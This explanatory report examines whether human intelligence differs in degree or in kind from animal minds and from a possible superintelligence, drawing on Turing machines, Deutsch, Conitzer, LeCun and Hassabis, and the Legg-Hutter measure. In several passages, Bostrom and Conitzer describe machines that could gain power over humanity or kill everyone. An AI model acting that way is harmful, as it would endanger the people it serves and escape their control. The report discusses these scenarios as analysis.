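# Is human intelligence a point on a scale from worms to superintelligence, or a class of its own?

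## What the question asks and the answers people give

People who write about artificial intelligence often say that a superintelligent machine would be as far above us as we are above some much simpler animal, such as a worm, an ant or a mouse. The comparison treats intelligence as a scale, with worms near the bottom, humans well above them, and a great deal of room above humans. A rival view puts human thought in a class of its own, because people can come to understand anything understandable, given enough time and the help of writing and computers. On this view a machine might think faster and remember more, but it would never be above us in the way we are above worms. The evidence comes from the theory of computation, attempts to measure intelligence, experiments on animals, brain anatomy, the history of tools and writing, and lately AI systems. Part of the dispute is much older than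 AI. Charles Darwin argued in 1871 that the minds of humans and the higher animals differ in degree and not in kind, and psychologists still disagree about whether he was right.

### The comparison in its several versions

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses a mouse to define how far superintelligence must exceed human intelligence. He sorts machines into three grades. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

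Chalmers acknowledges that the definition only makes sense if intelligence can be compared between very different systems, and that someone might argue no single property deserves the name. He sets that objection aside for now and assumes a measure that gives every system a value. Speed alone doesn't raise this value, so a mind identical to a human one but a thousand times faster would be no more intelligent in his sense.

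Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that he feared something far more intelligent than humanity would become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches." The interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, is from June 2023. He had earlier been an energetic critic of language models, and a forum post with a cleaned-up transcript is titled *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He also dwelt on how much more these systems know than a person and how much faster they run, by a factor of a billion in one remark. But knowledge and speed are quantities, and a very large advantage in them doesn't by itself show that people could never comprehend such a system.

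The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, develops the comparison through invented memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, humans who take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters breed them on enormous farms and drop them beside ant colonies to have something to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and no one could explain an anteater farm to them afterwards. In another, a fungus destroys colony after colony while humans who understand infectious disease try and fail to explain it to the ants. Conitzer grants that one can criticize the analogy on several grounds, but he uses it because no human author can give a direct example of an option that no human could have thought of.

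People use gorillas to make a slightly different point. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) complains that podcast guests still make animal comparisons before anyone has established what "intelligence" means, and traces the habit to a 2015 radio interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that interview, Bostrom argued that intelligence explains why humans have power over other animals, that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do, and that machines more intelligent than humans could have similar power over us.

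So the comparison can be a claim about distance (the mouse), comprehension (the cockroach and the ant) or power (the gorilla), and one of these claims can be true without the others. Conitzer describes a machine that merely outperforms people in speed, scale or engineering, and could kill them all, while its general understanding of the world remains in some ways worse than theirs. Such a machine would have power over people, as people do over gorillas, but it would not be beyond human understanding the way people are beyond an ant's.

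### What counts as a superintelligence

The standard definitions of superintelligence don't mention animals. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers). Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses, covers any mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest." From here on, "superintelligence" means a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all such domains. A program that only plays Go does not qualify, even if it plays better than anyone alive.

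A more recent definition, in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts, not just the best individual. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

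The definition specifies the year 2010 because humans become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard "better than humans" would otherwise keep rising. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues call this clearly against the spirit of the term, so they choose a group, a deadline and a toolkit that would not be enough to build one.

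Under all of these definitions, a system that greatly outperforms humans at everything is a superintelligence, even if it has no ability that humans lack altogether. So a person can expect superintelligence, even soon, and still reject the comparison with worms.

### Degree, kind and threshold

The claim that a superintelligence would be in "a different category" from us could mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from people interpreting it differently.

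They might just mean that it is very far up the scale. That would be a difference of degree, in which one mind has more of a capacity that the other also has. Such a difference can be any size. A person who can hold nine digits in mind differs only in degree from a person who can hold six, and from a machine that can hold nine billion.

Or they might mean a difference of kind, where one mind has a capacity that the other lacks however much time or help it gets. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most people who went to school can do it slowly on paper, so they have the capacity in this sense. An ant lacks it, because it could not multiply the numbers even with paper.

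Whether two minds differ in kind can depend on what the phrase "or help" covers. If help may include rebuilding the brain, no difference of kind remains, because one could in principle turn an ant into something that can multiply numbers. If no help counts, a mathematician without a pencil differs in kind from one who has a pencil. Conitzer's rule falls between these extremes. People may develop their knowledge, culture and tools, and they may talk to an AI, but their brains stay roughly as they are now.

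The remaining possibility is a threshold change, in which a new capacity appears when some gradually changing quantity passes a certain level. A threshold change can produce a difference of kind, because it is a way for a difference to arise rather than a third type of difference alongside "degree" and "kind".

The usual illustration of a gradual cause with an abrupt effect is water heated over a steady flame. Between 20 and 99 degrees Celsius, the water gets hotter and little else changes. At about 100 degrees, at sea level, it boils into steam, which takes up well over a thousand times as much room and, unlike liquid water, spreads to fill any container.

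Evolution works by small steps, but those steps could still produce a difference in kind. Small changes in a brain might add up to slightly better animals for millions of years, and then to an animal that can do something new, much as water heated gradually gets hotter and then boils. The comparison with water shows only that this is possible. We have to study animals and brains to find out whether it happened.

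In *Cognition spaces* (2026), Solé, Seoane and colleagues find the same division among researchers who study cognition in general, from single cells upwards. Some treat cognition as a matter of degree, with rudimentary memory and learning already present in cells that have no neurons. Others hold that a system either has cognition or lacks it, depending on its architecture, and warn that a looser definition would include anything that responds to its surroundings. Solé and colleagues point out that both camps assume in advance which features of a system matter for cognition.

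Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind." He still called the difference enormous, and supposed that it would remain immense even if some ape had been "improved or civilised" as much as the dog has, relative to the wolf. The psychologist Derek Penn collects Darwin's passages on this in *why are we so odd?!*, a set of lecture slides.

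In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli replied that Darwin was wrong. They argued that the biological continuity between humans and other animals hides an equally deep discontinuity in how their minds work, because only humans reason about relations between relations. They accepted that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and considered explaining how this discontinuity could have evolved one of the main tasks of cognitive science.

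### Four answers

In this report, "the gap below" means a proposed difference of kind between animals and humans, and "the gap above" means a proposed difference of kind between humans and a superintelligence. People accept or reject these proposals in various combinations.

Some see no gap anywhere on the scale. Genewein and colleagues come close to this view. They start from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance across all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On this measure, intelligence is a continuum with a theoretical endpoint that ever more powerful machines could approach but no computer could reach. They expect a superintelligence to be a clear step above human level, but they see that step as a long stretch of the same continuum.

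Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, draws a similar line. In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On the larger scale that Yudkowsky thinks we need for talking about AI, those two are almost at the same point, because their brains have the same parts with at most minor "engine tweaks," and the chimpanzee is far from both. This is a claim about distances between brain designs. A new capacity could still appear somewhere along the line, so the line alone does not rule out a gap.

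Others accept a gap between humans and other animals but deny one between humans and a superintelligence. The physicist David Deutsch takes this position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to explain anything explicable, which other animals cannot do. On this view, a machine could improve on human thinking only in such things as speed and memory. The theory of computation provides one premise for such views. As Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, no physical machine, however intelligent, will compute a function that a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) cannot. Whether a limit on computing is also a limit on understanding is a separate question.

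Conitzer describes a position related to this one, called "not much further to go." Perhaps a superintelligence would understand every subject at a level that a very talented person could just barely reach in one, after a lifetime of study and with some help from AI. People could then still give useful input on its decisions, as ants never could on ours.

Conitzer doubts it and leans towards a gap below humans and another above. The ants of the memoirs are fundamentally unable to understand what humans are up to, and Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident that nothing significant is similarly beyond humans. Conitzer offers quantum physics as a hint that something is, since a century of work has not produced a good intuitive grasp of it. Conitzer's working assumption in the chapter is that a machine could be to us as we are to ants, though Conitzer acknowledges that this is controversial.

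The last group doubts that there is a single scale. The closest example is Solé and colleagues, who place minds in spaces with several dimensions. Their space for systems without brains has separate axes for spatial, computational and developmental complexity. It runs from bacteria and slime molds up to a nematode worm, which they include to mark the boundary. Positions in the space are relative, with no unit of distance. Solé and colleagues treat cognition as graded, but they don't call the question of gaps meaningless, and they hope their maps will reveal "qualitative discontinuities" as well as similarities.

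| Answer | From animals to humans | From humans to a superintelligence | Someone who holds it, or comes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap anywhere | Degree | Degree | Genewein and colleagues |
| A gap below but none above | Kind | Degree | Deutsch |
| A gap below and another above | Kind | Kind | Conitzer, as a working assumption |
| No single scale on which the question makes sense | Depends on the dimension | Depends on the dimension | Solé and colleagues, in part |

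The first three rows cover three of the four possible combinations of answers to the two yes-or-no questions. The fourth, a gap above humans but none below, is also coherent. Darwin could be right that human and ape minds differ only in degree, and a machine could still have some capacity that both lack.

The two answers are logically independent. If an experiment showed beyond doubt that humans can do something no animal could ever learn to do, it would establish a gap below humans. It would imply nothing about machines without a further premise, such as that gaps of this sort keep appearing as intelligence grows. Similarly, a proof that nothing understandable lies beyond human reach would rule out a gap above humans, but it would leave open whether chimpanzees already have the same capacities in a weaker form.

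Doubts about a single scale are a serious problem for Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, because "as far beyond" makes no sense without distances to compare. They are much less of a problem for claims about whether human intelligence differs in kind, because one can ask whether an ant could ever learn to multiply without first ranking ants and people on a scale.

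## What the theory of computation says about a person with a pencil

People who believe there is a gap below humans but none above them, as David Deutsch does, rely on a discovery from the 1930s. The British mathematician Alan Turing found that a single simple machine, given enough time and storage, can compute anything that any other computing machine can. A bigger or more complex machine might finish sooner, but it would not compute anything new. A person with a pencil and enough paper seems to be a machine of this sort, while an ant does not. If that is the difference that matters, there is no class of intelligence above people.

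### Counting brackets

A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol, together with the current state, determines the next state. A coin-operated turnstile is a simple example with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.

Suppose we want such a machine to read a row of brackets, such as (()()), and report whether every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The obvious design uses the states to record whether none, one, two or three brackets are open. This works for rows nested up to three deep, but the machine has no state left to record a fourth open bracket.

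Any machine with a fixed number of states will misjudge whether some rows of brackets balance, however cleverly it is designed. If a machine with ten states reads rows of zero, one, two and so on up to ten opening brackets, starting afresh each time, at least two of the eleven rows must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are the rows of four and seven. Adding four closing brackets to each balances the shorter row but leaves three brackets open in the longer one. The machine was in the same state when the closing brackets began, so it gives the same answer for both rows, and one answer is wrong. The same reasoning applies to a machine with a million states, because adding states raises the limit on how many open brackets a machine can track but never removes it.

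If the machine also has a pencil, an eraser and a supply of paper, it can make a stroke for every opening bracket and rub one out for every closing bracket. The row doesn't balance if there is ever no stroke to rub out, or if any strokes remain at the end. This needs only two or three states, however deep the nesting goes. With several kinds of bracket, as in ( [ ] ), the machine writes down the brackets themselves and checks each closing bracket against the last unmatched opening bracket. Linguists use the term center-embedding for this pattern of one matched pair inside another.

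A machine that can write notes and read them back can do something that no machine limited to its own internal states can do, even with unlimited time. This is a very clear example of a difference in kind.

### Turing's clerk

Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing asked which numbers anyone could calculate by following rules, and he began by describing one of these human computers at work.

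The clerk writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing assumed that the clerk can take in only so many squares at a glance, just as we can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He also assumed a limited number of symbols and relevant states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be almost identical. He argued that the limit on states of mind doesn't seriously restrict the clerk, who can write more symbols on the paper instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

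Turing even found a way to leave the clerk's state of mind out of the description. The clerk could do one step, write a note explaining how to continue, then leave and forget all about it. On returning, the clerk would follow the note, do one more step and write a new note. The calculation would still get done, because everything it depends on is on the paper.

A Turing machine is a simplified model of this clerk. It has a fixed number of states. In his guide to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), B. Jack Copeland compares these states to the positions of a dial. The machine reads one square of an endless tape at a time, and it can write or erase a symbol there, move one square left or right, and change state. A table of rules specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. One of Turing's examples has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a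 blank square after each.

A machine's table of rules is itself a row of symbols, so one can write it on a tape. Turing used this to design the universal machine, which reads any other machine's table from its own tape and then does what that machine would have done. An ordinary laptop is a finite version of it. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* explains that a limited degree of complexity is enough even for harder tasks, and that more laborious ones need only more storage.

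A person can follow a machine's table too, because doing so takes no insight. Turing wrote in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, that a man with paper, a pencil and an eraser who keeps to strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine."

### The argument that nothing is above us

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, uses universality to reject the idea that machines could become so good at thinking that we would be like insects beside them. Others who take this view, especially in online debates about superintelligence, have spelled out what it implies about animals. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

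1. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation, given the instructions.
2. No machine, however intelligent, can compute anything that a universal machine cannot.
3. All thinking is a form of computation.
4. So a person can think anything that a superintelligence can think, apart from limits of speed and memory, and technology can make up for those.
5. Nobody can teach an ant or a chimpanzee to carry out arbitrary computations, so they differ from us in kind.
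6. So there is a gap below humans, and there is no higher class for a superintelligence to belong to.

Supporters of the view that human intelligence is a class of its own also point out that human civilization builds aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees never will. They argue that it is hard to name anything useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilization could not do before the end of the universe. However, people could not name such a thing if they were unable to conceive of it.

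The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch responds in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the problem is deeper, he says, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch thinks amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

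The claim that no machine can compute more than a universal machine is well supported, though it isn't a theorem. Turing admitted that any argument for his definition of the computable must rest on intuition. The case became stronger because the American logician Alonzo Church, working independently, proposed a very different-looking definition that covers exactly the same functions. Both were thinking of human clerks, and extending the claim to every possible physical device is a further step, but no one has found an exception. Quantum computers do some calculations much faster, but they compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot. There are also well-defined questions that no Turing machine can answer in every case, such as whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0, and a superintelligent computer couldn't answer them in every case either.

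The rest of the argument is less secure.

### Could someone train an animal to compute?

An ant may be universal hardware as well, because a universal machine can be very simple. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with four states, six symbols and 22 rules. An ant's brain has roughly a quarter of a million neurons, and in principle one could probably wire that many neurons to follow 22 rules. So if universal hardware were enough to put a creature in our class, ants would probably be in it.

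Supporters reply that it doesn't matter what an ant could do if it were wired differently. Nobody can teach an actual ant to run a program, whereas people can learn to do it and came up with the idea themselves. This seems fair, since rewiring an ant is not teaching it. But the argument now depends on what animals can learn, which we find out by trying to teach them rather than from theorems about machines.

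Some animals might also be able to follow Rogozhin's rules. The machine could be a long row of trays, each holding a colored token, with a marker beside one tray to show the current state. At each step, the animal would look at the marker and the token, replace both as the rule requires, and move the marker to an adjacent tray. A patient trainer might be able to teach this to a monkey by rewarding each correct move. With enough trays, the trained monkey would be a universal machine in the same sense as Turing's disciplined clerk, though it would have no idea what it was computing.

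Few people would conclude that the monkey could now think anything we can. They would say it was only moving tokens around. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program with a pencil might also be only moving symbols around.

### Carrying out a procedure and understanding it

The usual definition of computation deliberately leaves out understanding. Logicians call a method effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the method must demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from that person. Turing's result is about such methods. If a superintelligence is a computer program, the result guarantees that a person could execute the program by hand, but not that the person would understand what the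 superintelligence understood.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese messages. The rules are so good that people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet the person inside still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers disagree and say that the whole system of person, rule book and notes understands Chinese. On both views the person doesn't, so the dispute hardly matters for the question about superintelligence.

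Turing's forgetful clerk makes the problem worse. If everything that matters is on the paper, a million different clerks could each do one step. Together they might discover a deep theory without any of them knowing what it was about.

A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that a child in kindergarten could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic (the rules for combining true and false that computers are built on), so no basic operation of computing is beyond the child. But the child would have no idea what the operations were for or how they related to anything else, and might not even notice forgetting them.

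Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding. He thinks people are special because they create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. He wrote that the programs that existed in 2019 had "no idea what they are doing or why," although they ran on universal computers. So by his own account, a universal computer can lack the most important capacity that people have. The fact that people are universal computers therefore can't show that they lack nothing themselves.

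Deutsch believes that the capacity to explain comes all at once, so a mind has either all of it or none. He is fairly cautious about this in the passages that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces. He calls it conceivable that universality has more than one level, and says he assumes only tentatively that the attributes that arrived together in humans can't occur separately.

The remaining argument, the one against Rees, relies on the claim that the world is explicable. That can mean that someone could explain it, or that we could. Quantum theory was true when there were apes but no people, and no ape could have explained it, though nothing supernatural was involved. In the same way, something could be explicable to a superintelligence but not to us. Deutsch would presumably answer that apes are not explainers, whereas people are universal ones. He may be right, but that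 answer assumes what he set out to prove.

### What would a universal learner be?

People who extend the argument to animals often say that humans are universal learners, meaning that a human could come to understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and aids. The term resembles "universal machine," but that term has an exact definition. A universal machine, given the table of any Turing machine and that machine's input, produces the same output that machine would. Turing proved that a universal machine is possible by writing out its rules. To prove that humans are universal learners, one would first have to specify what counts as understanding, where the learner gets its information, and which subjects can be understood. No one has specified these precisely enough to allow a proof.

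No learner can do well at every possible problem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern to find, while the problems that arise under our laws of physics are a special selection that does have patterns. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 2019 passage in which the AI researcher François Chollet makes this point. The theorem therefore rules out a mind that would excel in every conceivable world, but leaves open whether people could learn everything in this one.

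Yampolskiy thinks human intelligence isn't general, by which he means able to learn anything that another agent can learn. He lists things that programs have done and people apparently can't, such as estimating what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting people's age and whether they smoke from photographs of the back of the eye. He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Suppose someone cut the nerve fibers that run from a baby's eyes to the brain, about a million from each eye, and reconnected them in a random order. The signals would carry the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's visual areas mostly make local connections and neighboring fibers would no longer carry neighboring parts of the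 picture.

These are good examples of things that people can't do with their eyes and ears. They are weaker evidence of a difference in kind, because the limits Yampolskiy describes mostly apply to people without computers. A person with a camera and a computer could work out the order of the scrambled fibers and look at the restored picture on a screen. The photographs of the eye are harder to dismiss, because a person could do the program's arithmetic by hand, arrive at the patient's age, and still not know what in the photograph revealed it.

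Another objection is that people differ in what they manage to learn. Some adults never master decimal points however long they study, and only a few people do original research in quantum physics. Critics ask those who see a sharp line between minds that can learn anything and minds that can't to name the IQ at which universality begins. Supporters would also have to explain why someone ten points below that IQ would not be universal, when an extra ten points above it would only save time.

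Supporters have decent replies. A brain injury or a disability doesn't show that human brains aren't universal, just as a broken laptop doesn't show that computers aren't. Many people who have never learned linear algebra might learn it with good teachers and twenty free years. And if humans were the first species to become universal, they should be only just past the threshold, since otherwise an earlier species would have crossed it first.

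But this last reply suggests that some healthy people fall just short, which most supporters don't want to say. The alternative is that the ability to learn new things varies by degree from person to person, and then nothing in the argument prevents a machine from having more of it than any human.

Deutsch holds that our ancestors could already think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed any attempt at novelty. If so, a species can have this crucial capacity for a very long time with little to show for it, and we couldn't find the line by looking at what a species has achieved.

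### Thirty-two million years

Strictly speaking, no real object is a universal machine, because none has an endless tape. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and nothing else to write on is a finite-state machine with about 2 to the power of 128 billion states, and it couldn't check whether brackets match if they were nested deeply enough. Some critics conclude that humans aren't universal either. The usual reply is that people can make more paper when they run out. That seems right as far as it goes, because people are then limited by the supply of paper rather than by anything about their minds.

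More paper doesn't remove every limit, though. Turing's clerk can still take in only a few symbols at a glance. This doesn't restrict what the clerk can calculate, because the clerk can always look again. But perhaps understanding a theory requires holding enough of it in mind at once to see how the parts fit together. Turing showed how symbols on paper can replace complicated states of mind in calculation, but no one has shown that this always works for understanding.

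A person with a pencil would also take far longer than a machine. Suppose the person does one step a second, without sleep or mistakes, and the machine does 10^15 (a million billion). The person would need about 32 million years to do what the machine does in one second. An hour of the machine's work would take the person 114 billion years, more than eight times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people alive could divide one second of the machine's work perfectly among themselves, they would finish in about 35 hours. But many calculations can't be divided like that, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

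Deutsch writes that technology can equalize speed and memory, by which he means that the person can use a computer instead of a pencil. That is true, but the computer then does the work while the person waits for the answer.

Computer scientists distinguish what a machine can compute at all (computability) from what it can compute with a realistic amount of time and memory (complexity). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with truth tables. To test whether a logical formula is always true, a person can try every combination of true and false for its variables. In principle this works for any formula, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. The table below assumes that a person checks one combination a second and a machine checks 10^15.

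| Variables | Combinations | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 12 days | about a billionth of a second |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 37 billion years | 19 minutes |
| 100 | about 10^30 | far longer still | 40 million years |

When each extra variable doubles the work, even a huge advantage in speed helps rather little. In any given amount of time, the machine can deal with about 50 more variables than the person. Some who deny a gap above us find this reassuring, because they expect much of the most useful thinking to involve searches that grow exponentially, where a much faster mind wouldn't get very much further. But their view depends on better methods not being discovered, and it has looked weaker since October 2026, when a machine-checked proof by OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how slow some of these searches must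 be, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that people who think about minds pay too much attention to what is possible in principle. One of his examples is a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation so far. If conversations have a maximum length, the list of replies exists as a mathematical object, but it would not fit in the observable universe. Aaronson thinks the important question is how quickly the time or memory a method needs grows as the problem gets bigger.

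If a difference between two minds would disappear given enough time, it is a difference of degree, even if that would take 114 billion years. So an advantage in speed can't put a superintelligence in a class above ours, but it could still let the machine solve problems that humanity won't last long enough to solve.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence does not exist and that people only have the illusion of being general. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun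 calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in practice, but he defined a general system as one that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

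Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider it far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems." People feel general, they argue, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

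The two sides are largely answering different questions. Hassabis is talking about what people could do with unlimited time and memory, while the paper is about what they can do with the time and memory they have. Hassabis also moves quickly from computing to learning. Turing showed that one machine can run every program, but learning means finding the right program. In theory, one could try every possible program until one fitted the data, but learning much that way would take billions of years.

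People can master only a tiny sliver of all possible tasks, but the same is true of every finite mind. Consider a rule that answers yes or no to each possible pattern of 20 on-off signals. There are about a million patterns, so there are 2 to the power of about a million such rules. Almost none of them can be stated much more briefly than by listing all million answers. A superintelligence could also master only a sliver of these rules, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI has to specialize. So the number of possible rules doesn't show that machines will be in a class above us. Showing that would take an example of something that a machine could understand and people never could. Chess isn't such an example, because LeCun himself attributes our weakness at it to speed and memory.

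## Whether one scale can measure worms, people and machines

The claim that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above worms requires a scale that covers all three and has meaningful distances. Chalmers simply assumed one. IQ can't be that scale, because worms can't take the test and a score only compares a person with other people. The average is 100, and on the usual scoring about one person in 44 scores above 130. By the same arithmetic, the highest scorer among eight billion people would get about 195, so "an IQ of 10,000" has no meaning.

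### A number for every agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and anything else that acts. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts, summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and turned that summary into a formula.

An agent, in Legg and Hutter's sense, receives signals from an environment and responds with actions, which the environment reacts to in turn. Some of the signals are rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. People also test animals with rewards, because they can't explain to an animal what a test is about. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the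 best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The score covers every environment that a computer could simulate, because being good at one game is not enough. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a longer formula produces the same four numbers and then 58.

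They measured the complexity of an environment by K, the length in bits (zeros and ones) of the shortest program that produces it. A row of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a very short program can print it. A row of a trillion random digits almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. The whole measure is then:

score of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward

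The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue, and higher still if it remembered more and planned further ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest score. It weighs up every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

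Legg and Hutter did not settle how high people would score. They thought people should do well in very simple environments, but because much of the brain is specialized for our own senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might not be far behind us. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a worm, because no program can compute K in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

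Even with exact scores, we could not tell whether two minds differ in degree or in kind. Suppose one environment rewards an agent for checking brackets nested up to three deep, and another does the same with no limit on depth. A finite-state machine can master only the first, while a machine that can write and reread unlimited notes can master both. This is a difference in kind, but it appears in the score as a number, like every other difference. The continuum that Genewein and colleagues take from this measure comes from adding up rewards, so it would appear whether or not there were gaps between minds.

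The weights cause another problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a K of 100 or less. A single environment with a K of 100 has a weight of about 10^(−30). So an ability that only mattered in very complex environments would hardly affect a superintelligence's score, even if no human could ever acquire it.

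### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. To define K, we therefore have to pick a universal machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 1 and K = 3, and an agent gets a reward of 1 in an environment it masters. The weights are 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125, so an agent that masters only the first environment scores 0.5 and an agent that masters only the second scores 0.125. On another reference machine, where the two values of K are swapped, the same agents score 0.125 and 0.5 respectively.

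Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. But two bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

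Eight years later Hutter co-wrote the most damaging criticism of the measure, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper describes an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven," where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell," where it is 0 forever. It shows that one can choose weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total and still give every other computable environment some weight. If AIXI begins with the wrong action, it scores less than 0.001, while any agent that begins with the right one scores more than 0.999. One can choose weights that give a similarly low score to any agent whose first action is known.

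Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer could run, there is a scale on which that agent scores very close to the maximum. Such a scale gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops rewarding an agent as soon as it does anything the favored agent wouldn't do. On one such scale, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective."

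The heaven-and-hell scale also has a gap. Every agent with a definite first action scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999, and two agents that differ only in that action score at opposite ends. A measure can therefore put a gap between minds that hardly differ, or place minds that differ in kind on a continuum.

It is fair to object that these scales are rigged, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural. But nobody has defined exactly what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable answer. Another option is to require that a machine be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still offers only a "partial answer."

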